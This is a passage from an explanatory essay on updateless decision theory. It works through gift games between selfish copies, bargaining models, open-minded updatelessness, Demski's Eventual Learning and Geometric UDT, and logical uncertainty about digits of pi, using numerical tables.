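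This choice affects what copies do. Suppose the copy in the gift game that would lose only 1 unit by giving learns that its twin would lose 3, and can then rewrite itself. It holds on to its 1 unit if it keeps its current selfish values, but gives if it restores the values it had the evening before. Either rewrite can produce an agent that doesn't want to change further, so reflective consistency alone does not favour the shared policy.

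### Negotiating the disagreement away

Kosoy thinks rational copies should be able to settle such disagreements, and compares the disagreements to those within a *hyperbolic discounter*, someone for whom a reward's value falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. On Monday such a person wants to get up early on Friday, but by Friday morning prefers to sleep. The person's selves on different days want different things, as selfish copies in different rooms do. Kosoy thinks it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, that failing to do so is irrational, and that a rational agent should reach consistent values through internal negotiation.

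A person's selves at different times can fail to cooperate well. *Agents can get stuck in self-distrusting equilibria*, a LessWrong essay, describes Dean, who wants to work hard and would get more done if he went to bed early. He stays up working because he does not trust tomorrow's self to use the rest well. The essay also models an agent as a series of selves that all want the same total reward. Each self keeps to a poor routine because it correctly expects later selves to punish any departure, so none can do better by changing course alone. Copies with opposed interests have even less reason to expect that they will negotiate a good arrangement.

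In Kosoy's own proposal for bargaining, agents play a game repeatedly. Each agent has a list of hypotheses about how the others behave. It starts with the hypothesis under which it can get the highest payoff and plays the best response to it. When the others' behaviour proves that hypothesis wrong, the agent switches to a less favourable one. In effect, each agent opens with a high demand and gradually lowers it.

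*Infra-Bayesian haggling* works through a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. Both agents begin by defecting, because each hopes to exploit the other. As their hopes fail, they lower their demands. If they do so at about the same pace, they should come to cooperate most of the time. If one lowers its demands slightly faster, it will probably end up cooperating while the other sometimes defects. If their priors are very different, they will probably settle on mutual defection.

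Kosoy first said that such agents would reach *Pareto-efficient* outcomes, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. While answering a question from Dai about the game with two updateless players and one causal player, Kosoy found that some of these claims were wrong and corrected them:

| Bargaining agents | Where they can end up |
|---|---|
| Two agents that lower their demands at a similar pace | An efficient outcome |
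| Two very different agents in a prisoner's dilemma | Mutual defection |
| Three or more agents, even identical ones in a symmetric game | An inefficient outcome |
| Three identical agents in Dai's game | All cooperate |
| Three different agents in Dai's game | One defects while two cooperate, or all defect |

Even identical bargainers can do badly by their own standards. In one of the essay's examples, three players divide a cake, and each names another as a partner. If two players name each other, they each get 5/12 of the cake and the other player gets nothing. Otherwise everyone gets 1/3. Each player starts by trying for 5/12, and eventually two of them succeed. A player who does not know which of the three it will be can expect ⅔ × 5/12, or about 0.28 of the cake, which is less than the 1/3 it would get if all three agreed never to pair up.

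Copies begin with the same prior, which should help them lower their demands together, but they then receive different evidence. An agent of this kind needs many rounds to discover which demands the others will accept, whereas copies in the gift game choose once and never see the result. Kosoy hopes to extend the approach to single games between agents that can read each other's code. In a later review of the essay, Kosoy wrote that even the argument for repeated games was informal and had not been stated as a rigorous conjecture.

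Kosoy's broader theory treats an agent's copies symmetrically, but it also has a consequence that is hard to reconcile with human values. One way to accept that consequence is to hold that only the best-off of several copies matters, an option Kosoy dislikes but has not ruled out. Dai still considers most of these problems wide open.

### What selfish copies would accept

Even if selfish copies in the gift game could enforce any agreement, the terms they would accept would still depend on what they knew when they agreed.

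Before either copy has seen a cost, both want the highest average, so they agree to give whenever their own cost is 1.

Now suppose each copy has seen only its own cost. Under the same agreement, a copy with a cost of 1 will certainly give, and has an even chance of receiving 2, so it expects

−1 + ½ × 2 = 0.

A copy with a cost of 3 will not give, and expects ½ × 2 = +1. The low-cost copy now expects only to break even, so it can still accept these terms but has reason to hold out for better ones.

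If both costs are known and they are 1 and 3, the low-cost copy refuses to give for nothing and the high-cost copy refuses a straight exchange of gifts. They can still make a deal if they are willing to use chance. Let the low-cost copy give for certain and the high-cost copy give with probability *q*. Then

low-cost copy: 2*q* − 1

high-cost copy: 2 − 3*q*.

Both gain if *q* is between one half and two thirds. At 0.6, each gains 0.2. Copies that cannot talk would also have to choose the same value of *q*, which is difficult if they disagree about what is fair.

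| When they agree | Low-cost and high-cost copy's payoffs, if the costs are 1 and 3 | Average for each copy over all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any costs | −1, +2 | +0.5 |
| After seeing both costs, without using chance | 0, 0 | +0.25 |
| After seeing both costs, with *q* = 0.6 | +0.2, +0.2 | +0.35 |

The late deal yields less on average because the high-cost copy sometimes spends 3 to give 2, purely to compensate its twin.

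One LessWrong commenter has suggested that most of the benefit of fixing one's values in advance lies outside such mutually beneficial trades. If versions of an agent are similar enough and follow EDT, they can often make those trades anyway. They cannot so easily arrange one-way help, from a version that happens to be well placed to give to one well placed to receive. The gift to its twin from the copy that loses little by giving is help of this kind.

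### Weights fixed before the parties know their position

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) examines the same issue for agents that reason alike but have different goals and cannot communicate. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximise one weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that give each agent the same expected gain. These weights can change when the agents learn something.

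In Oesterheld's example, two agents will each receive two buttons tomorrow that control a cake machine. Each agent can press only one button, either to send itself some cake or to send the other agent 20% more. The machine makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, and today neither agent knows which. The first agent values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite preference.

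Today their positions mirror each other, so equal weights seem fair. Tomorrow they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Under equal weights, all the cake now goes to the second agent, and the first would have done better with no agreement. An agreement made tomorrow might therefore count the first agent's utility double, in which case each sends cake to the other. The table shows the results if one press sends 1 unit of cake to oneself or 1.2 to the other, and the two flavours were equally likely:

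| Arrangement | First agent, if vanilla | Second agent, if vanilla | Average for each before they know the flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weights set after they know the flavour | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Weights set before they know the flavour | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Both agents would choose the last row today, although each knows it may end up with nothing. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit to the equal weights in advance and adopt an updateless attitude.

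The gift game works the same way. With equal weights, a copy gives whenever its cost is less than 2, which is the policy the copies would have chosen the evening before. In the deal with *q* = 0.6, the low-cost copy's payoff in effect has 1.5 times the weight of its twin's. A gift from the high-cost copy then adds 1.5 × 2 = 3 to the weighted sum and subtracts its cost of 3. The sum is the same whether or not that copy gives, so it can decide at random.

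Oesterheld connects equal weights with the economist John Harsanyi's *original position*, an imagined standpoint from which people choose arrangements without knowing which place in them they will occupy. Copies actually shared such a standpoint before they diverged. They also avoid much of the trouble that strangers have in comparing utilities. Multiplying one person's utilities by 100 doesn't change that person's choices, but it would let their preferences dominate any sum of everyone's utilities. Copies started with a single utility function, so they can use its scale to compare their utilities.

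If the first agent starts thinking about the problem only after learning that the machine makes vanilla, none of this gives it a selfish reason to accept the equal weights. It knows it would have agreed to them the day before, but it made no such agreement, and acting as if it had would leave it with no cake. Copies that never discussed the gift game before separating have the same problem.

Oesterheld doubts that timing matters much for agreements between agents spread across a multiverse, because one discovery is unlikely to reveal who gains and who loses overall. But it matters a great deal in the gift game, because the copies can learn from two numbers exactly who will give and who will receive.

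## The case for revising the prior without fully updating

A policy that copies settle on before they separate can only cover what they had thought of by then. Someone halfway through a board game, for example, may discover a rule that makes their plan a terrible one to keep. But if they switch to whatever looks best given everything they now know, they again face the losses that come from updating. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that the agent still choose its policy by a prior, but revise that prior when it finds that the prior left something out.

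### New possibilities and new evidence

A copy that sees red walls learns which of two known possibilities is true. If it instead thinks for the first time of a third room, with no lever and no money in it, it has conceived of a possibility its prior did not contain. Philosophers call this *awareness growth*.

Conditionalisation cannot handle awareness growth. Suppose an agent knows of two possibilities, X and Y, and is certain that one of them holds. It later thinks of a third, Z, which is incompatible with both. A comment on *Open-minded updatelessness* notes that conditionalising would leave the agent certain of "X or Y", so it could never give Z a probability above zero. The agent needs a new prior that covers all three.

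One popular rule for doing this, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities fixed. If X had 60% and Y had 40%, and the agent gives a new possibility, Z, 20%, then X drops to 48% and Y to 32%. The rule doesn't determine how much probability Z should get. Some philosophers reject it as a general norm, because thinking of Z can be a reason to favour X over Y. The label "open-minded" comes from a related programme in the philosophy of probability. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) examines whether such reasoners converge on the truth.

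An agent could prepare for surprises by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". Macé, Clifton and Kollin accept that this would make rash commitments less likely. But the agent would still need a way to decide what to do once it has thought of the specific thing.

An agent could also ignore awareness growth and keep following its original policy. Macé and colleagues call this *closed-minded* updatelessness. It is dynamically consistent, but the agent never corrects the oversights in its first prior. Sometimes it also leaves the agent without an instruction, for instance when the newly discovered rule forbids the move the policy prescribes.

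### Alice and the crazy predictor

Macé and colleagues explain their proposal with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first, after working out how she would respond to either move. Her payoff is -10 if they crash, -1 if she swerves while the predictor dares, and 0, her best outcome, if she dares while the predictor swerves.

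A normal predictor picks the best reply to Alice's policy. It swerves if she would dare whatever happens, and dares if she would give way to a daring opponent. An updateless Alice who knows only of normal predictors therefore commits to always daring, and expects a payoff of 0.

There may also be "crazy" predictors, who dare whatever Alice's policy is. They need not be irrational. A predictor might have unusual preferences, or might have committed itself to some idea of fairness that Alice has never considered. If Alice's prior gives probability *p* to a crazy predictor, her two main policies are worth

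always dare: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*

give way if the predictor dares: −1.

The second figure does not depend on *p*, because a normal predictor also dares when it foresees that she will give way. So Alice should plan to give way if *p* is above 1/10, and should always dare if it is below.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to always daring, then sees the predictor dare, which she had believed impossible. Only now does the idea of a crazy predictor occur to her. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she *should* have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that is best by that revised prior. The table compares her with a closed-minded Alice and with one who updates fully:

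| Revised *p* | Always dare | Give way if predictor dares | Closed-minded | Open-minded | Updateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Dares | Dares | Gives way |
| 0.5 | −5 | −1 | Dares | Gives way | Gives way |

In the first row, Alice sees the other car coming and knows that daring means a crash, but she dares anyway because the policy was worth the risk under the revised prior. The updateful Alice gives way at any value of *p*, since losing 1 is better than losing 10.

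The answer then depends on how Alice sets *p*. An agent that treats all newly conceived types of opponent as equally likely would set it at one half. Macé and colleagues think it slightly more realistic to consider what sort of evolutionary process could have produced each type. They take the rules for setting priors as given, without defending any particular ones.

### Exploiting an open mind

An agent can follow this proposal in two ways. In the version that is *optimal by the revised prior*, the agent replaces its prior each time its awareness grows. The new prior is the one it now thinks it should have had at the start. The agent then adopts the policy that is best by this new prior among those that fit what it has already done.

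A normal predictor can exploit this. Suppose Alice would set *p* to one half once she became aware of crazy predictors. The predictor foresees that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors, revise her prior and swerve. So it dares, although it would have swerved if she had been certain to keep her old policy. Alice gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0.

The *unexploitable* version closes this gap. The agent revises its policy as before, except where doing so would let someone profit from making it aware of something. In those cases it keeps to a policy that it found acceptable before its awareness grew. In Chicken, that means always daring:

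| Policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if *p* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way once aware | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |

No agent can always satisfy both standards, because in this game they require opposite acts. To be safe from the normal predictor, Alice must accept a policy that is worth 4 less by the prior she now endorses. Macé, Clifton and Kollin prefer the optimal version and think the other version overvalues avoiding exploitation. They argue that if Alice had known of crazy predictors from the beginning, she would have planned to give way and accepted that normal predictors would benefit.

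One commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment loses the advantage of having made it. That is true against opponents who are certain to be normal. The reply was that Alice gives up no expected value when it is calculated with the prior she should have had, and no other prior seems a better standard for judging her policy.

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a harder objection in the same discussion. If agents revise their priors whenever someone surprises them, others can control them by surprising them. A rival could adopt an outlandish threat so that the agent will think of it, add it to its prior, and give in. The reply was that this gives others an incentive only to make the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know about from the start.

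This reply works only if the agent separates the question of whether to consider a possibility from the question of how probable it is. A surprise can add crazy predictors to Alice's list without making them probable. If her principles set *p* at 0.05, the predictor's trick fails, and a normal predictor who foresees this will swerve. If she sets *p* at 0.9 because she sees the oncoming car, she has updated on the evidence, even if she calls it something else. The defence against Kokotajlo's rival therefore depends on the rules for setting priors, which Macé, Clifton and Kollin leave open.

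They also allow that an open-minded agent might want to close its mind if staying open-minded took too much computation, or if it expected to end up with beliefs or preferences that it now rejects. Other agents might also treat it better if it were closed-minded, for example because they could simulate a fixed policy more easily.

### One toss and many payments

Alice revises her prior because she has thought of something new. Abram Demski argues for a broader kind of revision in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He starts with a case in which the agent has overlooked nothing.

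As in counterfactual mugging, a coin lands heads and the agent pays Omega $100. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 based on the same toss, and it will keep asking every week forever. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted the agent would have paid on heads.

Under the prior, each week's payment is worth $4,950, like the first, so an agent that follows UDT never stops paying. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a branch it has known for nearly two years isn't real. Demski expects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by then.

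One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* saw no difference between the example and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Another asked why repetition should matter more than higher stakes, since the agent learns nothing relevant as the weeks pass. Demski conceded that the example mostly appeals to people who already share the intuition, and came to rely more on a second example.

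In this one, the agent's prior gives an even chance to life on Earth and life in Lizard World. The lizards richly reward any agent whose policy is to update. If the reward is worth *R* dollars, then by the prior

pay Omega on Earth: ½ × $4,950 = $2,475

refuse, as an updateful agent would: ½ × *R*.

If *R* is above $4,950, the updateless agent refuses Omega. It keeps refusing no matter how much evidence it gathers that it lives on Earth and that there are no lizards, because that evidence never changes the weights it uses to choose a policy. The No-mega objection to counterfactual mugging has the same structure. Demski adds that an agent cannot avoid such hypotheses just by starting with a sensible prior. The agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, and a broad prior will contain many strange worlds.

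A commenter pointed out that updateful agents have a similar difficulty. Someone who thinks God probably rewards people after death for avoiding apples will avoid apples all their life. Demski replied that an updateful agent can at least let evidence lower the probability of such a God. Another commenter suggested that lizards who reward updating might cancel out lizards who punish it. Demski admitted overstating the danger but doubted that everything would cancel.

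Demski's suggested remedy, *Eventual Learning*, changes which probabilities the agent uses. Let P₀ be the original prior, and let Pₙ be that prior conditioned on the first *n* pieces of evidence. At time *t*, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to Pₖ, where *k* may lag behind *t* but must eventually pass every number. The agent would be fully updateful if *k* always equalled *t*, and would follow UDT with its original prior forever if *k* stayed at 0.

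For example, suppose one piece of evidence arrives each week and *k* is *t*/10, rounded down. In weeks 1 to 9 the agent still uses P₀, so it pays Omega each time. In week 10 it starts to use P₁, which includes the result of the toss, and it stops paying. If the coin landed heads, it has lost $900 by then. But if Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent pays every time. In week 50 it uses the evidence only up to week 5, so it still treats the coin it has just seen as fair. The agent keeps most of the benefit of updatelessness, but it eventually stops acting for the sake of any one branch that did not happen.

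Demski bases this rule on an argument about which prior an agent ought to have, without insisting that the rule is a standard of rationality. Suppose people want to build an AI that uses their own prior, but they cannot tell which of two candidates describes it, and one candidate would lead to disaster. If the AI can find out which is right, they will want it to update on the answer. Demski argues that these people are in a similar position themselves, because they are also still working out which prior they should trust. An agent can then have good reason to be updateful about which prior is right and updateless about other things.

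In the 2024 essay, Demski considered the objection that an agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to stop updating, and answered that nobody had proved that updateless decision theory (UDT) would leave itself unchanged either. That answer is now somewhat weaker, because *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results about when several versions of UDT preserve themselves.

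### Bargaining between hypotheses

Eventual Learning limits how long an unreal branch can influence the agent. Demski also considers limiting how strong that influence can be, by treating the possibilities in the prior as parties to a bargain. The economist John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of gains, where each party measures its gain from what it would get without an agreement.

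In Demski's illustration, the agent has $500 and Omega will make five offers on the same toss. Without an agreement between the two branches, each would be left with nothing.

| Payments | Wealth on tails | Wealth on heads | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
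| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average pays all five times and ends up with nothing on heads. One that maximises the product pays twice.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that each branch would otherwise have nothing. If the heads branch could keep its $500, every payment would make it worse off, so it would agree to none. Demski acknowledges that this branch gets nothing in return and asks the reader to imagine the payments as part of some larger bargain.

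*Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski's later essay, turns the idea into a definite rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out what each would get if the agent simply updated. It then chooses the policy that maximises

(gain to hypothesis 1) × (gain to hypothesis 2) × …,

where each gain is the expected utility under that hypothesis minus what updating would have given it. Ordinary UDT adds up the expected utilities, weighted by probability, and has no such starting point. A variant of the new rule also takes account of each hypothesis's probability within the product.

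In Demski's example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and it will soon find out which. Filling a world with puppies is worth 90 to puppy-lovers, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 to rainbow-lovers. If people care only about their own world, UDT sensibly chooses to make whatever they turn out to want, because that policy has an expected value of ½ × 90 + ½ × 100 = 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of only 50.

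But people might care just as much about what happens in the world where they have the other values. Demski calls such hypotheses *nosy neighbours*. Always making rainbows is now worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, while giving people what they want is still worth 95. An AI that follows UDT will therefore make rainbows even after it learns that people love puppies. Geometric UDT rules this out, because the value to puppy-lovers would fall from 90 to 0.

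In that example there is nothing to trade. To see the rule find a bargain, suppose instead that the puppy-lovers' world can hold 50 puppies or 100 rainbows, and the rainbow-lovers' world can hold 100 puppies or 50 rainbows. A puppy is worth 1 to puppy-lovers and a rainbow is worth 3 to rainbow-lovers, wherever it is. (These numbers are made up for illustration.)

| Policy | Value if people love puppies | Value if people love rainbows | Average | Product of gains |
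|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update: make what people here want | 50 | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 450 | 225 | −50 × 300, so ruled out |
| Make what people in the other world want | 100 | 300 | 200 | 50 × 150 = 7,500 |

UDT picks the second policy and Geometric UDT picks the third. The third is still the best policy under some prior, but that prior has to give puppies a weight of at least 60%, while the agent's real probability is 50%. Demski calls the agent's real probabilities its "honest" prior and the adjusted ones its "fair" prior. Adopting the fair prior goes further than anything Alice does, because the agent changes its weights without having overlooked a possibility.

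Commenters on *Geometric UDT* questioned whether the change is an improvement. One argued that if people care equally about both worlds, making rainbows everywhere is right because rainbows are easier to make. Demski replied that the even odds describe uncertainty about what people truly value. If they love puppies, a universe of rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe, and Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are. But this is guaranteed only in comparison with updating. In the table, people who love rainbows get 300 under Geometric UDT and 450 under UDT.

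The rule also has technical problems. Another commenter noticed that if a policy does worse under two hypotheses, the two negative gains multiply to a positive number, so the rule needs a separate condition to exclude such policies. Demski points out that if two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences over policies, a gain under one is always a loss under the other. The product is then never above zero, and the rule cannot distinguish an improvement under every other hypothesis from no improvement. A very broad prior would contain many such pairs.

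Whether a Geometric UDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging also depends on how its prior is divided into hypotheses. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under heads compared with updating, so the agent refuses. If "Omega tosses a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, paying gains $4,950 on average, so the agent pays. Whether the low-cost copy gives to its high-cost twin depends on the same division.

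### When only one copy thinks of something new

Macé, Clifton and Kollin define open-mindedness for a single agent. Its implications for copies that have become aware of different things are inferences from their definitions and the gift game, and they do not argue for these implications.

Suppose that after the copies separate, one of them realises that the machine that delivers the gifts may be broken, in which case no gift ever arrives. The other copy never thinks of this. The first copy decides that its prior should have given a broken machine probability *b*. By that revised prior, the policy "give only when my cost is 1" is worth

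½ × 2 × (1 − *b*) − ½ × 1 = 0.5 − *b*

to each copy, if both follow it. At *b* = 0.3 it is worth 0.2, so the first copy keeps to it. The copies now have different priors but still act alike. At *b* = 0.6 the policy is worth −0.1 and the first copy stops giving, while its twin carries on. If the machine works after all, the first copy profits at its twin's expense.

So the copies still follow the same *rule*, which is to do what would have been best by the prior they should have had, but they may no longer follow the same *policy*. They would agree again if the second copy also thought of the broken machine, as long as both use the same principles for setting priors. Updateful selfish copies, by contrast, would still want different things even if each learned everything the other knew.

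The aware copy can do something about the mismatch, because it knows that its twin may not have had the same thought. In the Chicken example, Alice's policy can prescribe different acts for the same observation depending on what she is aware of. Copies could treat awareness in the same way, as part of the input. Suppose the numbered copies have settled on "A on 1, B on 2", which pays $10, and copy 1 then realises that the reverse arrangement would pay $12. If it switches alone, they win nothing. Switching whenever one is aware is the better policy only if

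12 × *r* > 10,

where *r* is the chance that both copies become aware, given that at least one does. That requires *r* to be above 5/6. Below that, an open-minded copy should leave the improvement alone. The burden falls entirely on the copy that has noticed something, since its twin cannot allow for a thought it has never had.

A further difficulty is that a selfish copy about to give up 1 unit for nothing has an interest in finding reasons why the policy was a mistake, such as the possibility that the machine is broken. An honest open-minded copy would ask how much weight the original agent should have given that possibility before it knew which copy would have to give up the unit, but nothing in the definition stops a copy from answering in its own favour.

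Open-mindedness also doesn't change the answer in the hard case of the gift game. A copy that learns that its own cost is 1 and its twin's is 3 has not conceived of anything new, so it has no reason to revise its prior and still gives. Eventual Learning would change the answer only over many rounds. If the copies drew their costs once and then played every week, the low-cost copy would give for a while and then stop. If they drew new costs every week, each copy would keep giving whenever its cost was 1.

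### Soto's objection

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on these questions, doubts that any such compromise avoids the basic conflict. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes a trade-off between learning and strategy. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can respond better to the world, but other agents can exploit that dependence. Ignoring the information protects the agent from this exploitation but may make it act stupidly.

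Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit that, and if it doesn't, the agent has been updateless about the information. On this view, open-minded updatelessness is a sensible search for partial commitments that look good by our present understanding of game theory, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

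According to a reply on LessWrong, an agent that knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded would hurt it can close its mind and still follow open-minded updatelessness, since closing its mind may be the best policy by the revised prior. Without such reasons, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness will do more harm than good.

This shows that the position is coherent, which Soto had not denied, but Alice still gets −1 from a normal predictor if she stays open-minded and still risks −10 from a crazy one if she does not. An agent can also be in an awkward position between the two situations, knowing that rivals can profit by surprising it but not how. Macé, Clifton and Kollin did not settle when an agent should close its mind. They left that for later work because it requires a model of what the agent expects to believe after its awareness has grown.

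A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* raised a similar objection with Demski, saying that an agent that updates can fall into traps and one that doesn't is entrenched forever, so an agent can't have the benefits of both updating and not updating. Demski answered that in repeated problems it can get one benefit in some cases and the other in the rest, as the agent does when it accepts two of Omega's five offers. The commenter replied that the choice in any particular case is as stark as before. Demski saw no conflict between the two claims, and there isn't one. An agent that pays only twice has given up $30,000 on tails to keep $300 on heads, and someone who fully trusts the even odds will still think it should have paid all five times.

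## Whether diverged copies can identify the same policy

In the gift game, two updateless copies that work separately will choose the same policy, because the table has only four rows and each copy can do the sums. In a harder problem, one copy may calculate further than the other or take different shortcuts, so they may choose different policies. Copies that want to keep to a shared policy can then fail because they disagree about which policy it is.

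### Dai's seven open problems

By 2023 Wei Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory, but that year he listed seven problems that updateless decision theory (UDT) had raised. He knew of no definitive solution to any of them and thought most were wide open. The right-hand column gives a suggested result that would settle each one.

| Open problem | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Agents with indexical values would discard them if they could | An argument for the particular values they should adopt instead |
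| Nobody knows how to be updateless about the results of calculation | A rule for which results to ignore that still lets the agent find good policies |
| UDT turns disputes about "which observer am I?" into differences in preference | An account of where those preferences come from |
| A lone causal player can do better than two updateless ones | A theorem about when an agent gains by becoming updateless |
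| Game theory is more confusing for updateless agents than for followers of CDT | A general prediction of what updateless agents do when they meet |
| UDT assumes that agents can read their own source code | A way to estimate from ordinary evidence how far another agent's choices match one's own |
| It is unclear how to reason about an output that an algorithm does not return | A definition that leads to sensible choices in the cases where current ones fail |

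Three of these are directly relevant to whether copies can find the same policy: those about calculation, source code and outputs that an algorithm does not return.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with each of two copies, but uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for the usual $100 if the digit is even and may award the usual $10,000 if it is odd. To rule out cheating, Soto suggests having the agent name a random number before it hears about the game, and using that number to determine which digit Omega uses.

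The digit turns out to be even. One copy has calculated it. The other has not, and learns it from Omega. Both now know the same fact, but if they ignore observations and not calculations when they choose a policy, they will use it differently:

| Copy | Weight it gives to "odd" | Value of paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the digit from Omega | ½ | ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 | Pays |
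| Calculated the digit | 0 | −$100 | Refuses |

The copy that heard the digit uses it only to look up what its policy prescribes, whereas the copy that calculated the digit treats it as known when comparing policies, so its estimates include no branch in which it wins the prize.

Before the copies separated, the agent did not know the digit and would have wanted both copies to pay. If Omega awards the prize only when both would pay, the calculating copy's refusal also removes the other copy's chance at the prize. To act alike, both copies must keep giving "odd" a weight of one half when they choose a policy, even after one has worked out that the digit is even. Forum writers call this *logical updatelessness*.

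An agent that cannot do this has a reason to avoid learning the digit, even though the digit might be useful for something else. Soto notes that if the agent knew the exact use, such as answering a question on a quiz show, it could plan to calculate the digit for the show and then forget it. But agents can rarely predict so precisely how knowledge will be useful.

The odd branch is also harder to make sense of than the tails branch of a coin toss, because a coin could have landed the other way but no consistent world has a different pi. According to the LessWrong post *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, there is no objective fact about what an agent would have believed if pi's digits had been different. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* questions whether an agent in such a branch could correctly work out the digit. One would expect it to find an odd digit in the odd branch, but the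 digits follow from ordinary arithmetic, so other results would presumably have to change too, and it is hard to say which.

### Why an agent cannot ignore every calculation

Choosing a policy is itself a calculation. An agent that ignored all arithmetic would have no reason to prefer a policy worth +0.5 in the gift game to one worth +0.25, because it would be ignoring the sums that produced those figures.

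Larger problems need far more calculation. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 series of LessWrong posts on making UDT something a computer could run, considers an agent that acts and then makes an observation at each of several steps. Its policy must specify an act for every possible history of observations. With two possible acts and two possible observations, three steps give 7 histories and 2⁷ = 128 policies. Five steps give 31 histories and more than two billion policies. Ten steps give 1,023 histories, and the number of policies has 308 digits.

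Descriptions of UDT usually leave out this work by assuming that the prior already contains everything the agent needs to know about how each policy would turn out. The series distinguishes *plannable* observations, for which a policy can list responses in advance, from *unplanned* ones. An estimate of how well a policy would do is unplanned because the agent needs it to choose the policy. The agent could add such estimates to its list of possible inputs, but it would then need new estimates to fill in a much longer table.

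An agent that cannot finish its calculations needs probabilities for their results. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a method for assigning them, called *logical induction*. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes it as a kind of stock market. Each day the inductor prices mathematical statements, while a slow process reveals more and more theorems. Each statement's price serves as its probability, and a good inductor leaves no easy profits for anyone who bets against it. If the distant digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7.

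Copies could use an inductor's early prices as their shared prior, because each could rerun the inductor's first few days and get the same prices. But Demski and colleagues point out that these early prices can be almost anything, since the inductor has done little computation by then. Copies that rely on them will agree on a policy, but the policy may be absurd. If they wait for better prices, the inductor may already have learned the digit of pi.

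Demski tried to combine the two in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses its prices to choose a policy for using the results of a longer run. In the digit-of-pi game, the short run should still give "odd" a probability of about one half, so the agent picks the policy of paying if the longer run shows that the digit is even. This suits copies well because the short run is the same for both, even if one later calculates further.

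Demski thought the method solved several of the test problems but gave little insight into the general problem. Someone must still choose the length of the short run. If it is too short to determine the digit, it may also be too short to determine which policies are any good.

### Garrabrant's attempt with universal inductors

Scott Garrabrant tried to build an updateless agent from an inductor that is never given a theorem. *Universal Inductors* defines a universal inductor as a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. The sequence must behave like a logical inductor that is never given a proof.

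Garrabrant's agent had two parts. One deduced mathematical facts. The other chose a policy for responding to whatever facts the first might deduce, without seeing them. For each policy, it used the universal inductor to work out the average utility of the worlds in which it would choose that policy. It picked the policy with the highest average, and the agent applied it to the deduced facts. Since the second part had seen no theorems, one might expect it to be uncertain about the digits of pi.

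An agent that reasons with a powerful universal inductor in effect knows the digits of pi before it calculates them. A short program can print those digits, whereas a string that matches pi for a billion places and then departs from it takes a longer program to describe. The inductor assigns more probability to the simpler string, so once a string has started like pi, it predicts that the string will continue like pi, even without being given the axioms of arithmetic. The agent therefore gives almost no weight to the branch in which the digit is odd and refuses to pay, just like the copy that calculated the digit.

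Garrabrant concluded that a universal inductor models uncertainty about which mathematical theory one is in, whereas the agent needed uncertainty about what a particular computation would output. A working prior would have to leave the digit of pi uncertain but accurately predict how different policies turn out. This is hard to arrange because the digit and the policies' outcomes are both outputs of computations.

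### Deciding which calculations to use

Soto and Demski later built mathematical learning into a framework based on logical inductors. Soto reports that the trade-off between learning and strategy remained, and with it a *free parameter*, because the theory doesn't determine what to update on. Countless rules lie between updating on everything and updating on nothing, each using some kinds of information and ignoring others, and they can't all be ranked on a single scale from less updateless to more.

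A free parameter is awkward for copies, because two copies can start from the same prior, set the parameter differently and choose different policies.

Demski and colleagues do not think highly of the version of UDT this work produced, but they describe a variant of counterfactual mugging that suggests how an agent might make the choice. Omega uses a biased coin, and every degree of bias is equally likely. The agent first watches some demonstration tosses. Omega then makes the official toss and asks for $10 if it lands heads, or may pay $100 if it lands tails.

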